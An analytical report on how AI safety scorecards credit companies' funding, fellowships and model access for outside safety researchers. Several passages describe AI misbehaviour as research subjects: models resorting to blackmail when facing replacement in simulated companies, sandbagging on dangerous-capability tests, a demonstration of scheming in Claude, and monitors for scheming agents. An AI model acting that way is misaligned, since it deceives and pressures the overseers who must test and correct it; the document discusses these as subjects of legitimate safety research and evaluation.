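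SaferAI, an organisation that assesses how AI companies manage risk, rated companies only on the promises in their written safety policies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The criteria fall under four headings: how a company identifies risks, how it analyses them, how it treats them, and who inside the company is responsible for this work. None of the four is about helping outside researchers. The nearest subject is probably auditing, which checks the company itself.

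A grant programme or fellowship would do little for a company's score here, because the graders read the company's framework and not its record. Help that the framework leaves out earns nothing, however large it is. SaferAI's staff acknowledge that a company may also not do what its framework promises. They assessed whether a commitment was present, not how good it was.

Promises in these frameworks have some legal weight. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework, with fines of up to $1 million for each violation of that framework, though the law is unclear about what counts as a violation. Vague wording also weakens the promises. The SaferAI assessment found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for significant actions. A company that wrote "we may offer researchers access where appropriate" would have committed to almost nothing.

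### The ratings side by side

The shares below are nominal. Their actual effect on a company's total depends on how well the company does on everything else, as Meta's score on AI Lab Watch shows.

| Rating | Where outside help counts | Share of the score | What earns credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLI Index, July 2026 | An indicator of its own, under Existential Safety | About 4% if reviewers weight indicators equally | Recorded practice, as reviewers judge it |
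| AI Lab Watch, July 2025 | "Boosting safety research", together with the company's own publications | Part of 14% | Practice, on public evidence |
| Transparency Index, December 2025 (Wan and colleagues) | Researcher credits and specialized access; five more indicators on testing, flaw reports and legal protection | 2%, or 7% with the other five | Disclosure, including disclosure that there is no help |
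| White House commitments, 2025 (averages from EA Crux Project) | Third-party reporting, which covers flaw reports only | One of several commitments | Practice that fulfils an earlier promise |
| *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025 | No heading of its own | None set aside | A written commitment |

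## What money and mentoring do companies give, and on what terms?

OpenAI's $7.5 million for the Alignment Project seems to be the largest recent cash grant for outside safety research that a rated company has confirmed as its own. Anthropic probably spends more on its fellowship, but it publishes no total. Companies also lend employees as mentors and give researchers small amounts of free model use. In some programmes a government institute picks the recipients, while in others a company employee proposes and supervises the project.

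### OpenAI's grants in 2023 and 2026

In 2023 OpenAI offered $10 million for outside research on "superhuman" AI, meaning systems much more capable than the people who have to control them. Its *Superalignment Fast Grants* lists topics including how to read what goes on inside a model and how to supervise work that people can't easily check. Academic labs, nonprofits and individuals could apply for $100,000 to $2 million. Graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship worth $150,000, half as a stipend and half for computing and research costs.

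OpenAI may not have paid the full $10 million itself. A reader commented on the forum post *OpenAI's Superalignment team has opened Fast Grants* that at least half the money came from Schmidt Futures, a philanthropic organisation, and that OpenAI publicised and administered the scheme. One comment is weak evidence, but if it is right, OpenAI gave at most $5 million. The Future of Life Institute's *Providing Deep Model Access to Safety Researchers*, part of the evidence for July 2025, credits OpenAI with the full $10 million and does not mention a partner.

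In 2026, OpenAI instead gave $7.5 million (about £5.6 million) to an existing fund run by the UK AI Security Institute. According to OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, the money creates no new selection process and doesn't influence the existing one. Experts had already reviewed a large pool of proposals, and OpenAI's contribution lets the fund pay for more of the good ones. Projects typically get between £50,000 and £1 million, and some also get computing power and expert help.

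The fund's topics, which include computational complexity theory, game theory, cognitive science and cryptography, are also further from a company's everyday work than those of the Fast Grants. The choice of fund is consistent with OpenAI's argument that outside teams should test different assumptions and explore ideas that fit no single company's plans, because today's main methods may stop working as AI advances. OpenAI has less say over this money than a company has when it writes its own call for proposals.

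OpenAI's contribution is about a fifth of the fund, which totals just over £27 million. The UK AI Security Institute has announced the first 60 awards and £12 million in new funding, nearly half of which would come from OpenAI's grant. The institute names Anthropic among the project's backers at its launch in July 2025. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* also lists Anthropic but doesn't give the amount of its contribution.

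The July 2026 FLI sheet credits OpenAI for its contribution to this fund, but Anthropic's entry doesn't mention the fund. Anthropic may have given much less, or something other than cash. Still, a reviewer who relied on the sheet would think that only OpenAI had supported it.

### The AI Safety Fund

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have also paid into a joint fund. It was established in October 2023 and totals more than $10 million, according to *AI Safety Fund* by the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that the four companies founded. Several philanthropic donors, including Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn, also contributed. The Forum doesn't break the total down by donor, so raters can't work out from it what any one company gave.

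The AI Safety Fund gave its first grants to researchers it had approached, to develop new ways to evaluate advanced models' capabilities and risks. According to Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*, the grants allowed work only on models that companies had already deployed. The fund said it would publish the results on its website.

The AI Safety Fund invited proposals for its second round in late 2024 and got more than 100. In December 2025, the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reported that 11 recipients had received more than $5 million, an average of at least $450,000 each. Apollo Research got a grant to build monitors for scheming by AI agents, and the University of Toronto got one to study how sanctions could regulate groups of AI agents. Other recipients are working on biological and cybersecurity risks.

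These grants are far larger than anything a researcher can get in API credits. But about a year passed between the call and the announcement, and the fund may be near its end. The Frontier Model Forum says it will spend what is left on narrowly defined projects, and it announces no new contributions. It has also run the fund itself since the original administrator, the independent Meridian Institute, said in June 2025 that it was closing.

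The FLI sheets for July 2025 and July 2026 don't list the AI Safety Fund for any company, even though the names of the fund's recipients and the total they received are public.

### The fund in Google DeepMind's entry

The July 2026 sheet from the Future of Life Institute (FLI) credits Google DeepMind with an "AI Safety Research Fund" that distributes $5 million to $15 million a year. If the figure is right, this is the largest regular grant programme in the sheet. According to FLI, the fund accepts applications on a rolling basis from academics, independent researchers and nonprofits. Its priorities include alignment, interpretability and tests for dangerous capabilities.

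The institute's source for this is a third-party grants directory, and Google DeepMind appears never to have announced such a fund. Another directory, Granted AI, removed its listing because the grant "couldn't be confirmed against an official source", but notes that it may exist under a different name.

The most likely explanation is that the directory was wrong, perhaps because it garbled the details of some other scheme. A company that wants applications from academics and independent researchers around the world has good reason to tell them where to apply, and recipients of a programme worth up to $15 million a year would normally acknowledge it in their papers. Still, Google DeepMind may give money privately, and it is hard to prove that a fund doesn't exist.

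The possible error affects two of the three kinds of evidence in Google DeepMind's entry, funding and deep model access. The only evidence listed under deep model access is that recipients of the same fund may get access to the company's models and infrastructure. Without the fund, the entry would contain only mentoring through MATS. The fund also accounts for the company's apparent improvement since the July 2025 sheet, which listed no funding from Google DeepMind.

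It could have affected the company's overall grade. Google DeepMind scored 2.01 in July 2026, just above the 2.0 required for a C. If reviewers weighted all the indicators in the domain equally, a grade half a letter lower for outside research would have lowered the overall score by about 0.02 points, making it a C-. Nobody outside the panel knows whether the reviewers gave the fund any weight. The institute could have settled the matter with one survey question, since Google DeepMind was one of the five companies that responded.

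On 11 June 2026, eight days after the institute stopped collecting evidence, Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) invited proposals for a share of up to $10 million. The money is for research on how large numbers of AI agents from different organisations interact. This funding can't be the fund in the FLI sheet, because it is a single round with an August deadline and a much narrower subject.

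Google DeepMind shares the cost of the $10 million funding call with Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government funder. Google's philanthropic arm also supports the call. The announcement doesn't give each partner's share. Applicants could ask for up to $300,000 or up to $1 million, depending on the tier, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA*. The organisers expected to name the recipients in autumn 2026.

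The topics partly follow Google DeepMind's own research. The call has four priority areas, including building simulated marketplaces for testing agents and finding ways to monitor agents in use. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety* says three recent papers inspired it, and the first it names is by Google DeepMind. Applicants write their own proposals within those areas, so they have more freedom than a fellow who picks from a mentor's list.

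### Company fellowships

In the Anthropic Fellows Program, mentors from the company pitch project ideas. Fellows choose one, shape it with the mentor, and work on it full-time for four months. The aim is a public result, usually a paper. Applicants don't need a doctorate or earlier publications. Anthropic took applications until 18 October 2026 for a cohort that starts in January.

A University of Chicago notice for students, *Anthropic Fellows Program*, lists a weekly stipend of $3,850 in the United States, about $15,000 a month for computing, and a shared workspace. Fellows mainly use open models and public APIs, so the fellowship gives them money and supervision more than special access to models.

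Anthropic doesn't say what the programme costs, but these terms allow a rough estimate. Four months is about 17 weeks, so the stipend comes to about $65,000 and the computing budget to $60,000, or $125,000 per fellow. More than 200 people have taken part since early 2025. At current rates, the total is about $25 million, over three times OpenAI's contribution to the Alignment Project. This may be too high, because earlier cohorts may have had smaller budgets and not everyone spends the full allowance. It may also be too low, because it leaves out benefits, office space and the mentors' time.

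Anthropic says that over 65% of its fellows have published work from their fellowship, and some of it is useful well beyond the company. One group tested 16 leading models in simulated companies and found that models from several developers resorted to blackmail when they faced replacement. Another built a method for tracing the steps a model takes towards an answer and released it for others to use.

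Anthropic also used some of the work directly in its products. One fellow developed a way to block whole classes of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) after seeing only a few examples. Anthropic calls this a key component of the safeguards on its more dangerous models. A company would normally pay its own staff for that kind of work.

The share of fellows who publish may have fallen as the programme grew. According to the University of Chicago's notice, over 80% of an earlier cohort produced papers. But the two figures don't show that quality has dropped, because recent fellows have had less time to publish and a "paper" may not be the same as "published work".

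Anthropic also uses its fellowships to recruit. Over 35% of fellows from past cohorts have joined the company full-time, which would be about 70 people if the share holds for all 200. An earlier version of its page, *Anthropic Fellows Program 2026*, put the figure for the first cohort at over 40%. Anthropic has spent about $360,000 on stipends and computing for each person it hired, by the estimate above. It also got four months of research from every fellow and could watch each candidate work before making an offer.

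The fellowship still benefits safety research when someone from physics or cybersecurity moves into safety work at Anthropic, and the company says it has helped many others into full-time safety jobs elsewhere. But a fellow who joins the company is no longer an outside researcher, so a rater who counts the fellowship as support for outside research is partly crediting Anthropic for adding to its own staff.

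The programme has also expanded beyond safety. USC Viterbi's *Apply Today* (2026), a careers notice from September, lists five tracks for the next round: AI safety, AI security, machine-learning systems and performance, reinforcement learning, and economics and policy. Some reinforcement learning projects may well concern safety, but making models run faster is ordinary product development. A rater who counts fellows to measure safety support will need to check which track each fellow was on.

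OpenAI announced a similar programme, the OpenAI Safety Fellowship, on 6 April 2026. The pilot runs from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027, slightly longer than Anthropic's. Fellows get a monthly stipend, computing support, API credits and a mentor from the company, and can work in Berkeley or remotely. In return they have to produce something substantial, such as a paper, benchmark or dataset. OpenAI (2026) says it will not give them access to its internal systems. Its priority areas include robustness, privacy and the oversight of AI agents. The announcement doesn't give the number of fellows, and the programme is too new to have figures on output or hiring.

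The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI announced the programme hours after The New Yorker published an investigation reporting that the company had dissolved its superalignment team and another safety team. The investigation may have influenced the timing of the announcement, but it is unlikely to be the reason for the programme, since a company can't arrange mentors, offices and a five-month timetable in a few hours.

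The FLI sheet for July 2026 leaves out this fellowship, which had been public for eight weeks when the institute stopped collecting evidence. No fellow had started by then, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the sheet credits OpenAI's promise to the Alignment Project. The institute probably missed the fellowship.

### Mentors at MATS and API credits

Mentoring newcomers at MATS can leave experienced researchers with less time for their company's own projects. Neither FLI sheet lists how many hours the mentors work or how many people they supervise, so readers cannot put a value on the mentoring.

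The 2026 evidence on MATS is also weaker than it looks. The Future of Life Institute lists one group, the joint Anthropic and OpenAI "MegaStream", under both companies. It gives the same six topics, in the same order, for that group and for Google DeepMind's. Its link for the Google DeepMind group goes to a MATS page that seems to belong to a single mentor. Six topics would be a lot for one person, so the institute may have copied the list from one entry to the other.

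API credits are the smallest form of help. Anthropic usually gives $1,000 and occasionally more, while OpenAI gives at most $1,000 and reviews applications every quarter. The FLI sheet described OpenAI's scheme in 2025 as one for safety and alignment researchers, and in 2026 as one for studying responsible deployment and societal impact. The later description is broader and could include work that has little to do with extreme risks.

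A thousand dollars is enough for a student to run a modest experiment on a company's models, but it is a small sum by the companies' own standards. An Anthropic fellow gets $15,000 a month for computing. OpenAI's $7.5 million contribution to the Alignment Project would cover 7,500 full credit awards. The FLI sheets don't include the number of researchers either scheme has helped.

Thinking Machines Lab, a newer company that the FLI Index doesn't rate, offers more per project, with up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, its service for training models. In *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (24 August 2026), the company asks for safety research on open-weight models. One suggested topic is whether training can improve a model's skill at defending computer systems without making it equally good at attacking them. Researchers can also propose their own topics.

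### Grants on neighbouring subjects

Since June 2026 companies have also announced grants that a rater could easily mistake for safety funding. OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) reports awards to independent organisations for 14 projects on economic opportunity and how society can adapt to AI. These projects may be worthwhile, but they aren't research on how AI systems fail or how to control them.

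Anthropic has moved its outside funding for economic research towards large grants, including some for big randomised trials, partly because it found many small grants hard to manage at once. The same difficulty might explain why companies like to hand safety money to an existing fund, or to give everyone the same $1,000 in credits, since both take little staff time.

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, may become a much bigger donor than the company. Granted AI's *OpenAI Foundation $1 Billion Grants* describes a $1 billion programme that covers health research and what the foundation calls AI resilience. Resilience includes children's use of AI, protection against biological threats, and model safety. The model safety part is meant to support independent testing, industry standards and basic safety research.

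The description doesn't specify how much of the $1 billion will go to safety research. Even 1% would be $10 million, more than the company gave the Alignment Project. Raters would then have to decide whether to credit OpenAI with the foundation's grants. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute described the foundation's funding plans in its evidence on how OpenAI is governed and didn't count them as support for outside research.

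### Announced, committed and paid

A sum in a scorecard can be money that a company has announced, committed or paid. A company *announces* money when it says how much it is willing to give, often as a maximum. It *commits* money when it promises a definite sum to a particular fund or recipient. The money is *paid* once the researchers have it. The FLI sheets include all three without labelling them.

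| Programme | What the public record supports | What the FLI sheets record |
|---|---|---|
| Superalignment Fast Grants | $10 million announced in 2023, perhaps half of it from another donor | 2025: the full $10 million, for OpenAI |
| Alignment Project | $7.5 million committed by OpenAI; an unknown contribution from Anthropic | 2026: OpenAI's commitment only |
| AI Safety Fund | More than $5 million paid in the second round, from several donors | Nothing |
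| Google DeepMind AI Safety Research Fund | No confirmation from the company | 2026: $5 million to $15 million a year, as if paid |
| Multi-agent safety call | Up to $10 million announced in June 2026, shared among partners | Too late for the 2026 sheet |
| Anthropic Fellows Program | More than 200 fellows; no published total | 2025 and 2026: the programme, with no total |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | Announced in April 2026; no published total | Nothing |
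| API credits from Anthropic and OpenAI | About $1,000 per researcher; no published total | 2025 and 2026: the amount per researcher |

The AI Safety Fund has the best evidence behind it, since it has paid named researchers, but the sheets give no company credit for it. The entry for the Google DeepMind fund reads as though the money goes out every year, even though no recipients have been confirmed. The institute could avoid much of this by recording what stage each sum has reached and asking for either a company announcement or a list of recipients.

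### How large the sums are

Companies' grants are small compared with what philanthropists give. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood Research, a safety organisation, runs on a $36 million grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, nearly five times what OpenAI gave the Alignment Project. Stan also reports that the next wave of philanthropic money depends on AI companies' stock market listings, so this funding isn't entirely independent of the companies.

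These sums are even smaller relative to the companies' revenue. OpenAI's revenue reached a rate of $10 billion a year in June 2025 and has grown a great deal since. Even at that older rate, $7.5 million is 0.075% of a year's revenue, or less than seven hours' worth. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, had revenue of $350 billion in 2024. The $10 million for multi-agent research equals about 15 minutes of that revenue, and the company's partners are paying part of the $10 million.

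Anthropic's fellowship has cost an estimated $25 million since early 2025, or roughly $14 million a year. That is about 0.3% of revenue at the rate of $5 billion a year that Anthropic passed in August 2025, and four times OpenAI's share. The percentage has surely fallen since, because Anthropic's revenue has also grown quickly. The fellowship is also the programme in which the company has the most influence over the topics and gets the most back, in research it can use and people it can hire. This makes it harder to count the fellowship alongside in-house safety spending.

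## What kind of model access earns credit?

Companies keep some kinds of model access for their own staff, so outside researchers can't buy them even with plenty of grant money. Raters credit companies that share more, but they use the term "deep access" loosely. The Future of Life Institute has applied it to giving an outside scientist an employee's permissions, a service any customer could buy, testing a model before its release, and weights anyone can download. Specialists in model testing use a stricter scale. On that scale, the outside testers companies selected in 2026 mostly got fairly shallow access, and the companies that published weights gave the deepest.

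### From the public interface to employee-level access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access to a model into three levels. Black-box access lets outsiders send requests and read the answers. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internals and some ability to train it. White-box access gives outsiders a full view of the internals and full control of the model.

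Each level contains smaller steps. To see what they add, suppose a researcher suspects a model of sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on tests of dangerous skills.

When a researcher uses the public interface to ask a model to break into a simulated computer system and it fails, the cause may be unclear. The model may lack the skill, it may have refused to try, it may be sandbagging (deliberately underperforming), or a separate filter may have blocked the request. Limits on the number of requests customers can send can also leave the researcher with too few results for a reliable statistic.

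Higher usage limits help testers distinguish real changes in a model's behavior from chance. A model's answers vary from run to run, so a suspicious drop from 60% to 50% may only become clear after hundreds of attempts. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), Google DeepMind gave its outside testers higher limits than business customers get, but not unlimited use. Z.ai told the institute that it set no limits for its testers.

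The next step is access to visible reasoning, or chain of thought, the text a model writes before it answers. Companies often hide this text from customers or show only a summary. This text might show the model deciding to fail the test. But a model's written reasoning doesn't always match how it reached its answer, so an innocent-looking chain of thought can't rule out sandbagging.

A helpful-only model, or the normal model with its filters switched off, lets testers rule out refusals as the reason a model fails a task. If this version still fails, the model either lacks the skill or is hiding it. This access also helps people who test the safeguards. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes giving government testers versions ranging from completely unprotected to fully protected. The testers could develop an attack on an unprotected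 model and then refine it against increasingly strong defences.

All of this is still black-box access, because the researcher sees only what goes into the model and what comes out.

Grey-box access includes log-probabilities, which show the probability the model assigns to each possible next word. A researcher can see directly that the model gives the correct answer a 30% chance, instead of asking the question a hundred times to estimate it. Grey-box access also includes fine-tuning on the researcher's own data. If a little training on correct answers makes the test score jump, the model probably already had the skill. Charnock and colleagues write that fine-tuning gives a more reliable upper limit on what a model can do, provided the company doesn't filter the training data.

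With white-box access, the researcher can read and change the model's activations during the test. A probe, a small detector trained on those activations, may pick up signs of sandbagging that never appear in the text. The researcher can also use gradients, which show how a small change to each of the model's internal numbers would affect the output, and can train the model towards any goal. As of January 2026, no outside evaluator had piloted white-box access on a closed model, so the evidence that it works better comes from open models.

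Employee-level access may go further and include unreleased models, internal tools and help from colleagues. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research got this access as an Anthropic contractor under a standard confidentiality agreement. He was building a demonstration of scheming in Claude 3 Opus and had done most of the work at Redwood by prompting the model. The access let him train Claude, and members of an Anthropic safety team joined the project.

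Outside researchers may increasingly need access to unreleased models as companies use AI to do research. *Model access for third parties*, a forum post from June 2026, cites a forecasting model in which, in February 2029, a company's best internal model speeds up its software research 84-fold, while outsiders who get models six months later manage a 3.3-fold speedup. The author expects this to overstate the gap, because outsiders often do other kinds of work. A commenter added that people who study models, rather than use them as assistants, gain more from fine-tuning them and seeing their internals.

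### Information and time

A researcher also needs information about the model and enough time to use it. Charnock and colleagues treat these as separate dimensions and combine all three into "access levels", abbreviated AL:

| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | Time | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including helpful-only versions and visible reasoning | Minimal, such as the system prompt and a list of safeguards | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
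| AL2 | Grey-box, including log-probabilities and fine-tuning | More, such as how the company ran its own tests | At least 20 business days | Models with much greater abilities |
| AL3 | White-box | Most, such as a breakdown of the training data and full internal test reports | More than 20 business days | Cases where the release depends on the results |

Testers need information about the system to interpret their results. If a model won't answer a dangerous question, a tester who has seen the system prompt (the company's standing instructions to the model) can check whether the prompt forbids the answer. Testers also need enough time to test well. In three weeks or less, they can usually run existing tests and find obvious weaknesses, but they can't design new tests or repeat the ones that went wrong.

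More access of one kind can't fully replace another. For example, a tester who can only query the model will struggle to find a hidden backdoor even with the full training data, and a tester who has only four days can make little use of a large set of internal reports.

The European Union has a similar list in its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, whose safety chapter appears in *AI Act Documents*. Companies that sign the Code promise to have independent outsiders evaluate models that could pose risks on a large scale. There are exceptions, for instance for a model that is no riskier than one already assessed. The outside evaluators should get:

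- adequate access to the model, including "as appropriate" its activations, gradients, raw output scores and chains of thought, and the version with the fewest safeguards
- relevant information, such as the system prompt, training data and past test results
- enough time, with at least 20 business days given as an example that suits most cases
- adequate computing power, staff and engineering support.

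"As appropriate" gives companies a lot of discretion. Charnock and colleagues believe that AL1 is the minimum under the Code, so a company could comply without letting anyone fine-tune a model or inspect its internals. They acknowledge that other interpretations are possible.

Companies have often given testers less than even the 20 days, which is four working weeks. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute recorded that the longest access any outside tester got before release was two to three weeks at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Eight months earlier Google DeepMind had reported three to five weeks. The longest period in the institute's evidence is more than five weeks, which xAI reported in its own 2025 survey answer without naming the testers. Charnock and colleagues, who relied on public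 information, found no company that had given more than 20 business days.

The paper and most of the Code's list are about evaluators who help to judge whether a model is safe to release. Someone studying how neural networks represent lies needs access to a model's activations for many months, but could probably use last year's model. The Code's rules for the period after release come closer to meeting those needs. Signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards, and must publish the criteria for choosing among applicants. Such a programme would be open to researchers the company doesn't already know. But because signatories have promised to provide this access, a rater might reasonably give it less credit than help a company offers unprompted.

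### What the Future of Life Institute has counted

The entries for deep model access changed a lot between the Future of Life Institute's July 2025 evidence and its July 2026 evidence:

| Company | July 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Employee-level access for Greenblatt | Deeper access reserved for a few testing partners |
| OpenAI | A public fine-tuning service | Deep access reserved for trusted outside assessors |
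| Google DeepMind | Weights of Gemma 3, not a frontier model | Possible access for recipients of a fund the company has never confirmed |
| Meta | Weights of its frontier model | Early versions of Muse Spark for outside testers |
| xAI | Weights of Grok-1, not a frontier model | None found |
| DeepSeek | Weights of its frontier model | Weights, and copies saved during training |
| Z.ai | Weights of its frontier model | Weights of its frontier models |
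| Alibaba Cloud | Not rated | Weights of Qwen models |
| Mistral | Not rated | Weights of several models |

In 2025 the institute listed OpenAI's fine-tuning service even though any paying customer could use it. The 2026 edition says deep access must go beyond what a public interface offers, but it also lists fine-tuning rights as an example. The 2025 sheet omits two earlier examples from OpenAI that fit this definition better. According to Stein-Perlman's *AI labs can boost external safety research*, OpenAI let a few safety researchers use GPT-4 before its release, and in 2023 it gave academics including Jacob Steinhardt and Daniel Kang permission to fine-tune GPT-4.

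Anthropic's 2026 entry has a different problem. The institute quotes the phrase "a very limited number of pre-deployment testing partnerships", which Anthropic also uses when refusing access. On the help page for its AI for Science programme, Anthropic tells scientists who ask for non-public models that it can't provide them and that it keeps such access for its testing partners. It doesn't give non-public models to members of its credit programme for safety researchers either. The entry is therefore better evidence that ordinary applicants can't get deep access than that Anthropic supports them with it. A reviewer who saw only the quotation could easily have read it as a point in the company's favour.

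Selected testers' access was also fairly shallow. In July 2026 the institute listed helpful-only models as the highest level of access for outside testers at OpenAI and Meta, and a model with its filters off as the highest at Google DeepMind. All of these count as black-box access on Charnock and colleagues' scale. Meta's entry had therefore changed from white-box access for everyone to black-box access for a few chosen organisations, but both editions listed it under the same heading.

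Even selected testers don't always get a version without safeguards. In the comments on *Model access for third parties*, one person noted that METR had publicly reported having unrestricted access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. Another wrote that Apollo Research had no access to Anthropic's Claude Fable without strict filters on AI research. A rater who recorded only that both companies work with outside testers would miss this difference.

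### When access ends

OpenAI is closing the fine-tuning service that earned it an entry in 2025. According to its page of planned shutdowns, on 7 May 2026 it stopped organisations that had never fine-tuned a model from starting. On 2 July it shut out those that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. From 6 January 2027 nobody will be able to start a new fine-tuning job.

Customers can keep using the models they have already fine-tuned until OpenAI retires the underlying model. A user in the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* wrote that only variants of GPT-4.1 and the small reasoning model o4-mini were still available for fine-tuning, and that o4-mini would become unavailable before the end of 2026. OpenAI plans to retire GPT-4.1 and its mini version on 14 January 2027. A researcher who fine-tunes one of them in the first days of that month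 will have less than two weeks to study the result, unless OpenAI agrees to sell dedicated capacity after the retirement date.

Credit for access like this seems to lapse without comment in the FLI Index. The institute was still collecting evidence when OpenAI announced the closure, but the 2026 entry mentions neither the service nor its end. Reviewers grade each edition on new evidence, so OpenAI loses whatever credit the service earned but receives no further penalty for withdrawing it.

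Letting the credit lapse is fair to a company whose project has a natural end. Greenblatt and his colleagues published their results in December 2024, and nobody would expect Anthropic to keep his account open indefinitely. In that case, the July 2025 edition arguably gave the credit late. A general service is different because researchers plan around it. Others also need the same model to repeat an experiment, which is why Charnock and colleagues consider stable access important. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) recommended that companies provide clear and stable model versions. It also recommended an access programme with an independent intermediary, which could make it harder for a company to drop a researcher it found inconvenient.

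Companies can also withdraw access from established partners. Anthropic has praised the benefits of giving government testers in-depth access to its systems. But in September 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that the company had declined to let the UK AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. The FLI evidence from July describes access for testing partners as a standing arrangement. A rater could account for such changes by recording when each kind of access began, who can apply and whether the company has promised to continue it.

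### The dispute over open weights

In its evidence on outside research, the Future of Life Institute describes the weights that Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral publish as "de facto" deep access, which counts in their favour. For DeepSeek, it also notes the copies saved partway through training, which researchers can use to study how a model's behaviour develops. Mistral's complaint to Axios about the treatment of open models doesn't fit this evidence.

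The institute is right that released weights give deep access. Anyone who has them can read activations, compute gradients, remove refusals and train the model towards any goal, which amounts to white-box access. They don't need to apply to the company, and the company can't take the model back.

Open weights do less well on the other two dimensions. Researchers can't learn from the weights alone what was in the training data, how the company trained the model to be safe or what its internal tests found. They have unlimited time to study the model, but only after the company publishes it, when their findings can no longer affect the decision to publish. Large models also need expensive computers. Researchers can't use the weights to study the filters and monitoring that a company puts around its own service.

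The entries for Alibaba Cloud and Mistral are also vague. The institute credits "Qwen models" and "multiple Mistral models" without saying whether they include the flagships. It was more careful in 2025, when it labelled Gemma 3 and Grok-1 as non-frontier.

Open weights also create a risk that other kinds of access mostly avoid. Anyone who downloads a model, whether a researcher or a criminal, can strip its safeguards. The Index covers part of this risk in its Current Harms domain, with an indicator on protecting safeguards from fine-tuning, so the same release can raise a company's score in one domain and lower it in another. If reviewers weighted indicators equally, support for outside research would count for more than twice as much as the fine-tuning indicator, so these two alone wouldn't penalise open models. But openness may also lower a company's scores on other indicators, and nobody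 outside the panel can add up those losses.

Mistral argues that businesses using its models can build in the controls they need, and that open models check the power of a few closed companies. Leaving controls to customers might explain Mistral's average of 0.67 on a Stanford safety benchmark that rewards refusing harmful requests, since a developer that does this may train fewer refusals into its models. But DeepSeek and Z.ai, which also publish their weights, scored 0.80 and 0.81.

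Openness can't explain most of Mistral's overall result either. The company didn't answer the survey, and the institute urged it to publish a safety framework and engage seriously with existential safety. It could do both without withdrawing any model weights. With equal weighting, going from nothing to an A for outside research would raise its overall score only from 0.33 to about 0.50, which is still an F.

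Stein-Perlman faced a similar but stronger complaint about an early version of AI Lab Watch. One reader said the site seemed to penalise companies for open-sourcing their models. A second reader, who had given feedback on the project, at first disagreed, then checked the criteria and called the problem a bug. A company could in principle publish weights and still score well if it had a good process for assessing risks. But the site also gave points for measures that no company can reliably impose on a downloaded model, such as checking customers' identities. Stein-Perlman accepted that the criteria were flawed but didn't think fixing them would change any company's score at the time.

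Those criteria were about how companies deploy their models. Stein-Perlman included Meta's Llama weights in his list of ways companies help researchers. He added that past releases seemed fine but that publishing weights would probably become dangerous as models grew more powerful. This seems a sensible way to handle the dispute. A rater can give full credit for the access and count the danger separately, as long as the rater doesn't also award points for things only a closed company can do.

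### What it would cost to share more

Companies could give outsiders much of what open weights provide through structured access, in which researchers work through a controlled interface while the model stays on the company's computers. The idea is older than most of the scorecards. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, noted that companies were restricting their best models for commercial reasons and out of fear of misuse, which made it hard for outsiders to get enough access for important safety research.

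Stein-Perlman argues that much of this access would take companies little effort to provide. In a 2024 post on AI Lab Watch, he wrote that they could easily let safety researchers fine-tune their models. More tentatively, he suggested that researchers who study a model's internals could send their code to the company, which would run it on the private model and return the results. Anthropic had reported that working with METR took significant scientific and engineering support, but it hadn't explained why. Stein-Perlman couldn't see why it would be hard to provide an interface to a version of the model without filters or safety training.

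He is probably right about helpful-only models. By 2026 OpenAI and Meta had already made such models and given them to outside testers, so letting a few more vetted people use them should take little extra work. Running an outsider's code on a private model is harder, because someone at the company has to check that the code doesn't copy anything it shouldn't.

Security is the more serious cost. Charnock and colleagues describe several ways in which access can go wrong:

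- Log-probabilities can reveal trade secrets, since researchers have used them to work out the size of a model's hidden layers.
- An evaluator with a helpful-only model could use it to plan a cyberattack.
- Notes on how to get past a safety filter could help attackers if they leaked.
- An evaluator who works with several companies might carry know-how from one to another without meaning to.

Charnock and colleagues recommend precautions that other industries already use with auditors, such as accounts that expire automatically, access only to what the task requires, records of what each person did, and secure rooms for the most sensitive documents. These take staff time, but companies can reduce it by appointing one coordinator and following a common standard, so they don't have to negotiate each arrangement from scratch. Charnock and colleagues conclude that AL2, which includes fine-tuning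 and log-probabilities, is clearly within reach for the leading companies. However, they had a small number of professional evaluators in mind, and the risk grows with the number of people who get access.

A commenter on *Model access for third parties* suggested that a company could probably give outsiders the same access as its employees without raising the total risk much, if there were only a fifth as many outsiders as employees. That seems plausible if the company vets outsiders as carefully as it vets its staff.

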